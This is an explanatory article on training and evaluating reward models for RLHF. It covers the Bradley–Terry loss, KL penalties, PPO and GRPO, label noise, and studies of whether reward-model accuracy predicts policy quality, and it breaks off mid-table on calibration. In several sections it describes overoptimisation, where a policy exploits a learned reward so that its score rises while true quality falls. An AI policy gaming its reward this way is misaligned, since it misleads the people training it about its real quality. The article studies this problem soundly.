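# Training reward models for RLHF: calibration, margin losses, multi-task learning and pre-training

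## How a reward model is trained and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a rule that separates a good answer from a bad one. People compare responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to give any response a number, called its score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its responses get higher scores. Researchers first tried the method on control tasks and video games, and began applying it to language models in 2019. ChatGPT made it famous, as Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The reinforcement learning step uses only the scores, with no human judgement, so errors in the reward model pass directly to the policy.

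### The pipeline

Much of the later work follows the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI turned GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

Contractors then produced the preference data by ranking between four and nine model responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. Each pair consists of a prompt, a response labelled chosen and another labelled rejected. "Chosen" means only that the response was judged better than the other. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that both responses in a pair can be wrong, and a model can still learn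 from the comparison.

Other teams collect pairs one at a time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at every turn. The workers picked one and marked how strongly they preferred it. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight, however strong they were.

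The researchers train the reward model on the pairs, then use it to train the policy. The policy starts as a copy of the supervised model. It generates responses to a set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each finished response, and an optimiser changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Optimising a policy too hard against a reward model makes the policy's outputs worse. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies against an early reward model to varying degrees. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better, but further optimisation lowered quality, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference. This problem, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or drops, is called overoptimisation.

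The usual defence is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy π and a frozen reference model π_ref, normally the supervised model. For a prompt x, the divergence is an average over responses y drawn from the policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

It is zero when both models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy shifts towards responses that the reference model rarely produces. The policy then maximises

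E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the score and β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of drifting. Take a response that the policy produces with probability 0.02 and the reference model with probability 0.005. The log ratio is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so at β = 0.1 the response loses about 0.14 from its reward. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the term: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy close to the sort of text on which the reward model trained. Teams differ a good deal in how hard they lean on it. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001. Their divergence typically stayed below 100, so the whole deduction came to less than 0.1, and they suspected that they could have done without it.

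### From comparisons to a loss

A reward model is usually a language model with a different final layer. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that converts its internal state into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers take that layer off and attach a linear layer with a single output, the scalar head. The network processes the prompt and response together, and the head computes

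r(x, y) = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state at the last token and w and b are learned. The last token is the natural place because the network works from left to right, and only there does the state draw on the whole text. (A generative reward model has no such head: it is a language model that writes out a verdict.) The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. The InstructGPT team used reward models of 6 billion parameters throughout, partly to save compute and partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

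No label in the data gives the correct score for a response. The labels record only which of two responses somebody preferred, so training needs a formula that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets

P(i preferred to j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Writing each strength as p = e^r lets r take any value. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) then gives

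P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Call the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's the score gap, Δ. The model assigns probability σ(Δ) to the label that the annotator actually gave. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms, and maximum likelihood means finding the network weights that make the product as large as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns maximising into minimising. Each pair then contributes

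loss = −log σ(Δ)

which is the Bradley–Terry loss. Its slope with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(Δ)), so for the network's weights θ the gradient is

∇loss = −(1 − σ(Δ)) · [ ∇r(x, chosen) − ∇r(x, rejected) ]

A training step therefore pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down. The size of the push is 1 − σ(Δ), the probability the model gives to the opposite label.

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. The gradient pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, with a magnitude of 0.31 for each. If the scores could move freely by that amount, they would become 1.51 and 0.09, the gap would widen to 1.42, and the loss would drop to 0.22. If the annotator had picked the other response, the gap would be −0.8, the loss 1.17, and the gradient magnitude 0.69, more than twice as large. Pairs that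 the model already ranks correctly with a wide gap contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap at 0.8, so the probability, loss and gradient don't change. The same is true for any constant, and the constant can differ between prompts because the loss only compares responses to the same prompt. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself. Doubling both scores, however, doubles the gap and raises the predicted probability from 0.69 to 0.83, which can be checked against the data. Comparisons therefore determine the size of the gaps but not the zero point, which teams set by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and the InstructGPT team did the same with its contractors' demonstrations.

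When a ranking of several responses to one prompt is split into pairs, the same response appears in more than one pair. The InstructGPT team found that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. They stopped the overfitting by putting all the pairs from a prompt into one batch element and averaging the loss over them. This also saved computation, because the network had to process each response only once.

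### How noisy the labels are

People often disagree about these comparisons. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers picked the same response on only about 63% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. That figure is on the low side. Bai and colleagues had not filtered workers by agreement, and they suspected that the roughly 320 pairs they checked were unrepresentative. Closer supervision helps somewhat. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their labellers and monitored them throughout, reported 77% agreement between labellers and researchers, and 73% among the researchers themselves. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

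An agreement rate of 63% implies that roughly one label in four is wrong, if every pair has a right answer and two annotators each find it independently with the same probability q. They then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.63 when q is about 0.75. Some disagreement reflects real differences of taste rather than mistakes, but the effect on training is similar.

Noise of this kind limits accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. On news summaries, a kind of text that it had not trained on, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time. That looks poor until one learns that the labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. (Whether higher accuracy yields a better policy is a separate matter.)

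Disagreement also keeps the scores finite. If everyone prefers response A to response B, the loss keeps falling as the score gap Δ grows. If only 63 people in 100 prefer A, the average loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = 0.63, which is a gap of about 0.53. Under ideal conditions, the gap therefore reflects how divided people are. A reward model is calibrated if this also holds on new data.

### What best-of-N, PPO and GRPO respond to

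A trained reward model can steer outputs in several ways, which do not all depend on the same features of its scores. The table shows how three changes to the scores of four responses to one prompt affect the result of each of three common uses. The middle column assumes that the reference model gives all four responses equal probability and that β is 2.

| Scores of the four responses | Best-of-4 keeps | Probability of the top response under the best KL-penalised policy | GRPO advantages |
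|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | the fourth | 69% | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| 6, 7, 8, 11 (add 5) | the fourth | 69% | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| 2, 4, 6, 12 (double) | the fourth | 93% | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| 1, 2, 3, 12 (raise the top score only) | the fourth | 98% | −0.80, −0.57, −0.34, 1.71 |

Best-of-N samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy. Bai and colleagues mostly used N = 16 when they collected data this way. Only the order of the scores matters, so any transformation that preserves the order doesn't change the selection.

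Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that the InstructGPT team used. It compares the reward for a response with a prediction from another network, the value function. It then raises or lowers the response's probability according to the difference, and clips the update so that no single step moves the policy far. With the KL penalty in place, the policy that PPO is working towards has a closed form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

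π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The score enters the formula only as r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The optimal policy moves further from the reference model and puts more probability on the top response. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect, because it multiplies all the terms by the same factor, which normalization cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt have the same optimal policy. Real runs stop short of the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the scaling effect better than its size. Some implementations rescale the combined reward afterwards, but the policy still depends on the scale of the scores because the score and the KL penalty have already been added together.

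Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the value function. For each prompt it samples a group of responses, scores them, and gives response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If every score r becomes a·r + c, with a > 0, the mean becomes a times the old mean plus c and the standard deviation becomes a times the old one, so a and c cancel in the advantage, even if they differ from prompt to prompt. *SetGRPO* (2026) tested this directly by shifting and rescaling the rewards of frozen response groups, and the training coefficients stayed essentially unchanged. The KL penalty does not make the scale matter again, because standard GRPO adds it to the loss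 as a separate term instead of subtracting it from the reward.

GRPO uses the relative spacing of the scores as well as their order, because standardisation preserves that spacing, whereas best-of-N uses only the order. In the table's last row, the order is unchanged, but the third response's advantage has gone from zero to clearly negative. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about nonlinear transformations of continuous rewards in general.

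Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify errors when the scores come from a learned model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of one group of responses that scores 0, 0.5 and 1 and another that scores 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which look alike after standardisation. If the small differences in the second group are mostly reward model error, GRPO gives that error as much weight as the large differences in the first. The experiments in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) support this. Removing the division improved results where rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. The Dr. GRPO variant only subtracts the mean, so the scale of the scores matters again.

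### Where reward models are still used

Training on mathematics and coding no longer depends much on learned reward models, because a program can check the answer or run the tests. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a recent recipe from Amazon, reserves RLHF for open-ended quality, where no such check exists. It trains an open base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, in eight stages: supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of agent task, and finally RLHF. RLHF comes last because a learned reward is the easiest kind to exploit, and a short, late stage gives the policy less time to exploit it.

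The scores came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model, and the prompts came from HH-RLHF, a dataset Bai and colleagues released in 2022. Training used 75,815 of that dataset's prompts, none of its preference labels, and no newly collected human labels. Earlier choices of prompts had failed. Unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts damaged coding and instruction following. Prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, were too hard for the reward model to score consistently, and scientific reasoning got worse. Instruction-following and agent prompts failed too, because the reward model did not reliably detect whether a response met complicated constraints.

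Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point. The reward model gave chosen responses in HH-RLHF an average score of −4.23 and rejected responses in Arena Human Preference an average of 12.08. Chang and colleagues warn against ranking the datasets on such figures, since the scores have no common zero. Their length penalty nonetheless depends on where zero falls, because it lowers the score of an over-long response only when the raw score is positive. Adding a constant to every raw score would not affect GRPO on its own, but when this penalty is applied first, the constant changes which responses lose points.

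On Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to open-ended prompts, the stage raised the win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. These gains are large for a single late stage, but the before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the effects of the reward model, the prompts and the length penalty. On creative writing, the finished model still trailed the vendor's own post-trained version of the same base, which had a win rate of 60.3%. Scores on the other benchmarks the team monitored during the run changed by at most 1.3 points.

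## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

Researchers who propose a better way to train reward models usually report higher accuracy on held-out preference pairs. Accuracy is cheap to measure, while measuring the effect on the policy takes a full reinforcement learning run and a fresh round of human judgements. Treating accuracy as a stand-in for policy quality rests on a short argument:

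1. Accuracy on held-out pairs measures how well the reward model has learned people's preferences.
2. Reinforcement learning optimises the policy for whatever the reward model has learned.
3. Gains in accuracy therefore pass to the policy.

When Meta's researchers built the Llama 2 chat models in 2023, they held that, other things being equal, a better reward model directly improves the chat model. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, expected reinforcement learning performance "to improve roughly in proportion with preference modeling capabilities", because a policy's ability to achieve good behaviour should depend closely on the preference model's ability to recognise it. This was a forecast, since their experiments covered preference models but not policies trained against them.

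The argument omits several limits of test accuracy. The test responses are fixed and often come from other models, while the policy keeps producing new ones. Accuracy depends only on which response scored higher, but many reinforcement learning algorithms also use the size of the difference. Accuracy also counts every misranked pair equally, even if the policy would never produce either response. Experiments since 2022 show that these limits matter, though accuracy is still a useful predictor of policy quality.

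### Overoptimisation against a gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how response quality changes with more optimisation against a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" model in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with its scores, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimised against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

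The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and setting the starting policy's gold score to zero, they found that these curves fitted well:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β·log d)

Here α describes how quickly optimisation produces gains at first, and β how quickly overoptimisation reduces them (this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to N = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

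The quality of a reward model matters more the harder a team optimises against it, as an example with invented coefficients for best-of-N shows. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the gain is 1, and is back to zero at d = 4. Suppose also that a better reward model halves β to 0.125. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-N is log N − (N−1)/N, so d = 1 takes about six samples per prompt and d = 2 about 150. With six samples, the gain is 0.75 for the original reward model and 0.875 for the better one. With 150, the gains are 1 and 1.5.

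In the experiments, larger proxies led to higher gold scores. Under reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every proxy size, so the benefit came from a smaller β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Repeating the same data for four epochs did not improve the gold score, while four times as much fresh data improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the effect of dataset size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) aims to address this gap.

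In one test, they examined whether two proxies with the same validation loss hold up equally well under optimisation, regardless of the mix of model size and data that produced that loss. They found "some weak evidence" that the proxies do. This gives the accuracy argument some support, but the test conditions were favourable to it. All the models came from one family, the labels contained no human disagreement, and the measure was loss, not accuracy.

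Gao and colleagues also considered the simplest explanation of overoptimisation, in which the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise. Picking high-scoring responses then partly means picking lucky noise. If both parts follow normal distributions, the gold score rises by a fixed share of the rise in the proxy score:

s = Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

Under this explanation, the gold score would grow more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. The observed gold scores did fall, so the proxies' errors cannot have been simple noise of this kind.

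### How well accuracy predicts the result

If errors were simple noise, accuracy would be all anyone needed to know about a reward model. For normal distributions, accuracy and the share s are tied together by

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) numerically computed how the share of the apparent gain that is real varies with reward model accuracy. The share is half at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy. In experiments, many reward models did not fit this curve well. Among models with similar accuracy, some showed almost no drop in the gold score as optimisation went on, while others showed a clear decline.

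The experiments used ten reward models trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a different share of its training labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. Each combination produced two policies, one optimised against the proxy and the other against the gold model, with identical settings. Dividing the first policy's gain in gold score by the second's gives the share of the available improvement that the proxy delivered. Accuracy was measured on RewardBench, a widely used set of preference pairs.

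The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. The relationship is stronger than Wen and colleagues suggest when they call it weak. But they did find large differences between policies whose reward models were equally accurate, which a correlation of 0.61 allows. Randomly flipping labels is also a mild way to damage a reward model. Public reward models differ in their biases as well as in how noisy their labels were, so accuracy could easily be a worse predictor for them.

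The correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance depended on the choice of test pairs. The most informative pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO, probably because PPO pushes the policy further towards high-scoring responses. Matching the subject of the test prompts to the task helped with best-of-N but not reliably with PPO. For example, accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results. Testing on responses from the same model as the policy brought no consistent benefit, but testing five responses per prompt instead of two helped slightly. Expected calibration error, which measures how far a reward model's probabilities are from observed preferences, hardly correlated with the results (0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06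 for PPO).

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They saved reward models at many stages of training and used them to train question-answering policies with PPO. Separate reward models then rated the policies' answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. The best policy on each measure came from a moderately accurate reward model.

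This evidence is weak. The most accurate reward models in the comparison reached only 69% on relevance, 77% on factuality and 70% on completeness, and the evaluators were hardly better, at 70%, 78% and 71%. Evaluators so close in accuracy to the reward models they check may share those models' mistakes or add their own. The policies were T5 models, all with fewer than a billion parameters, and all the questions came from one dataset. Picking the best result from a grid of accuracies and training lengths also favours lucky runs. Chen and colleagues suspect that the most accurate reward models had overfitted, but leave testing this to future work.

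*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes to compare policies trained with different reward models. The researchers trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of nine strong public reward models, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits a policy directly to preference pairs. For each of 8,000 prompts, the starting model wrote 16 responses. The response the reward model scored highest became the chosen one, and a response of random rank became the rejected one. The researchers then put the nine policies and three unmodified models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

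The best policy, trained with the 70-billion-parameter Athene reward model, earned a rating of 1216, against 1178 for the starting model. Four of the nine policies were no better than the starting model, including the one trained with the largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter version on questions with checkable answers (63% against 60%), but it produced a worse policy (rated 1173 against 1204).

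Across all nine policies, however, accuracy was the best predictor that Frick and colleagues found. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), includes 16,038 human comparisons from the same website, and accuracy on these had a correlation of about 0.77 with the policies' ratings. Focusing on the categories of prompt where a reward model was weakest raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one domain. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings, but the team had picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, which left little variation from which to estimate a correlation. With only nine policies, the estimates are also imprecise. By the usual approximation, an observed correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true one between about 0.2 and 0.95.

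The use of DPO also favours accuracy in this comparison. The reward model only decided which response to label chosen and which rejected, so the size of the score gap did not affect the policy's training. Accuracy should work best for methods like this, which use only the ranking.

The same is true of best-of-N, where the evidence is much stronger. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench in which most questions have one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on mathematics, coding, factual and other tasks. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

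With PPO the pattern was different. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which initially averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Poor reward models produced worse policies than good ones, but beyond a decent standard, extra accuracy made almost no difference. Every suitable reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark raised the policy's average to about 60.

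A suitable reward model turned out to be one related to the policy. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct scored well on the benchmark but trained the Tulu policy badly, even though Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu come from the same base model. Results also dropped when the reward model had trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues conclude that an accurate reward model is necessary but not sufficient for training a good policy. They advise teams to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading that reward model.

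A shared lineage can't be strictly necessary, though. The Rufus-Air team improved a GLM policy on open-ended prompts with a reward model built on Qwen3. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Rufus-Air trained with GRPO and used a different model family and a different kind of test. But the lineage finding isn't enough to establish a general rule.

### Correct rankings with very small score gaps

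Unlike best-of-N and DPO, PPO uses the size of the scores. For example, a policy might assign a probability of 0.5 each to a good answer and a bad answer to a single prompt. Two reward models both score the good answer higher, so both have perfect accuracy, but one gives a score gap Δ of 0.01 and the other a gap of 2.

The policy computes its probabilities from a number for each answer, called a logit. If p is the probability of the good answer, the gradient of the expected score with respect to that answer's logit is

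p(1 − p)·Δ = 0.25·Δ

The gradient for the good answer's logit is 0.0025 with the small gap and 0.5 with the large one, which is 200 times as large. The gradient for the bad answer's logit has the same size and the opposite sign. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the probability of the good answer rises from 0.5 to 0.501 with the small gap and to 0.73 with the large one.

With a KL penalty, training longer doesn't remove the difference. At a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best possible policy gives the good answer a probability of 0.525 under the first reward model and almost exactly 1 under the second.

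GRPO's standardisation would remove the difference in this example. If half of the answers in the group are good, the advantages are +1 and −1 under either reward model, and both gradients become 0.5. In real groups, the standardisation would also amplify the reward model's errors.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) generalized this observation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, using the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over responses drawn from the policy. In the example it is p(1 − p)·Δ², or 0.000025 for the small gap and 1 for the large one. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score.

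A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow to improve the policy, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can improve it quickly if it gives a very high score to one excellent response that the policy sometimes produces. The best reward model for one policy can also be a poor one for another, because the variance depends on which responses the policy produces. The proofs of both results assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable logit for every possible response.

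They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using a high-quality reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. All six reward models and the true reward had the same overall scale.

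| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
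| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The correlation with accuracy is negative largely because the perfectly accurate rewards at the bottom of the table improved the policy slowly, and Razin and colleagues warn that it would not be negative for every set of reward models. The average of reward variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

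These results concern speed, and when training continued for longer, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. Accurate reward models also gave more true reward for the same KL divergence. A further experiment with four public reward models showed that high variance does not help without accuracy. Training with RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance, raised that model's own score the most for every policy, but the true reward did not rise to match because the model's rankings were poor. The best reward model differed between policies. Razin and colleagues used a simpler policy-gradient algorithm than PPO for most of this work, and they report that the theory's implications also hold for GRPO.

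For best-of-N, Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, which fits the strong correlation in RewardBench 2. The theory may also explain part of the accuracy paradox. On relevance and completeness, the reward models that trained the best T5 policies gave more variable scores than the most accurate ones. On factuality they gave less variable scores, so variance can't fully explain that result.

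### Reward errors that do no harm

Accuracy treats every misranked pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which errors actually slow a policy down. In their simplest setting, where learning about one response has no effect on the others, the logit of a response y grows at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is its current probability, r(y) its score and V the policy's average score. Two kinds of harmless error follow directly. If a response scores below the average, its logit falls, and it hardly matters whether the score is slightly or badly wrong (unless the response was in fact the best one). If the policy almost never produces a response, an error in its score has almost no effect on training.

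Some reward model errors help the policy. One of their experiments has an excellent response with a true reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8, and many bad ones with −1. If the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01 for the excellent response, 0.2 for the mediocre one and 0.79 for all the bad ones together, the average reward is −0.62. The excellent response's logit then grows at 0.01 × (1 + 0.62) = 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.62) = 0.284, more than 17 times as fast. The policy concentrates its probability on the mediocre response. By then the average reward is close to 0.8 and the excellent response is rare, so the policy shifts toward it very slowly.

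Suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1. The average drops to −0.98, and only the excellent response's logit grows. Shang and colleagues proved that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the excellent response starts out rare enough. For the same reason, the policy can get stuck on a bad response that is wrongly given a middling score, even if that score is too low for the policy to settle on it in the end.

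The proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a very simple policy, but a similar trap appeared in a real language model. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, giving half the reward for satisfying either one could produce a policy that satisfied only the easy one. Giving a reward only for satisfying both sometimes produced a policy that did so. When the two constraints were about equally hard, both reward schemes tended to work.

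They used this theory to build a modified accuracy that doesn't count a misranking as an error if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. They tested it with 13 reward models and four small policies, treating a separate reward model's scores as the true reward. Modified accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and picking the reward model with the highest modified accuracy usually lost less true reward. But modified accuracy's rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. So far, knowing which errors are harmless in theory has only modestly improved the choice of reward model.

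### Judges that write their verdicts

Generative reward models write a verdict instead of producing a score, so when the policy learns only which response won, the size of a score gap can't explain differences between them. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared such judges on creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as better, and used its verdicts to train smaller judges. These were either "answer-only" judges, which give just a verdict and were trained by supervised fine-tuning, or "thinking" judges, which write out their reasoning first and were trained with GRPO.

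The researchers then used each judge to train policies by online DPO, in which the current policy writes two stories for each prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes the picked story more likely relative to the other. They rated the policies on the Elo scale used in chess, based on pairwise comparisons by the gold judge.

Training the judge raised the policy's peak rating. With a judge and a policy of 4 billion parameters each, the peak was 961 with a trained answer-only judge and 476 with the same judge untrained. Training also raised the peak for thinking judges, to 803, but the advantage didn't last. By step 460 that policy had dropped to 501, while the one with the untrained thinking judge was at 542. A team that trains for a fixed number of steps and keeps only the final policy could draw the wrong conclusion about which judge is better.

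A more accurate reward model did not always produce a better policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a thinking judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The judge's accuracy against the gold judge's labels rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a stronger policy than the 300-step version. Thinking judges were also more accurate than answer-only judges at every size, yet the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak score in seven of eight matched comparisons. Across all eight, the average difference was 126 points in favor of the answer-only judges, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in five.

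One possible reason, suggested by Raychev and colleagues, is that a thinking judge can reach the right verdict by bad reasoning, which then fails on the new kinds of story the policy writes. GRPO rewarded these judges only for the final verdict. *R-Align* (2026) gives this hypothesis some indirect support. In that paper, the accuracy of generative reward models predicted RLHF results only weakly, while a score that also assessed the judges' reasoning correlated at 0.947 with those results on the HelpSteer3 dataset.

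The comparison between thinking and answer-only judges has a serious weakness, because the two kinds differ in training method as well as format, and the gold judge is itself an answer-only model. Its ratings may therefore favour policies trained by answer-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different and much larger model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42, close to the 40 expected by chance. High gold ratings also did not guarantee varied writing. In the set-up with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy at its peak began with the same line.

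## What it means for a reward model to be calibrated

A reward model is calibrated if σ(Δ), with Δ taken as the first response's score minus the second's, matches how often people actually prefer the first. As *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) puts it for predictors in general, predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time. Formally, for every p between 0 and 1,

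P( people prefer the first response | σ(Δ) = p ) = p

The curve σ(Δ) therefore gives a testable win rate for every score gap Δ. The higher-scoring response should win 62% of the time at a gap of 0.5, 73% at 1, 88% at 2 and 95% at 3. The model is overconfident if that response wins less often than predicted, and underconfident if it wins more often. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequencies against the predicted ones.

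Under ideal conditions, the Bradley–Terry loss produces a calibrated reward model, but with limited data it often doesn't. A large network can learn to rank almost all of its training pairs correctly, and it can then keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps between scores, however much people disagree about those pairs. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that miscalibration in classifiers can get worse even while their error rate improves.

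### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort n predictions into bins B₁ to B_M by predicted probability and compute

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · | freq(B_m) − conf(B_m) |

where conf is the average predicted probability in the bin and freq is how often people preferred the first response. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared error

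Brier = (1/n) · Σ (p_i − y_i)²

where y_i is 1 if people preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second.

Suppose a reward model scores 100 pairs, with one human judgement for each, and its gaps come in only three sizes.

| Score gap | Pairs | Predicted win rate of the higher-scoring response | Actual wins | Prediction after doubling every score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
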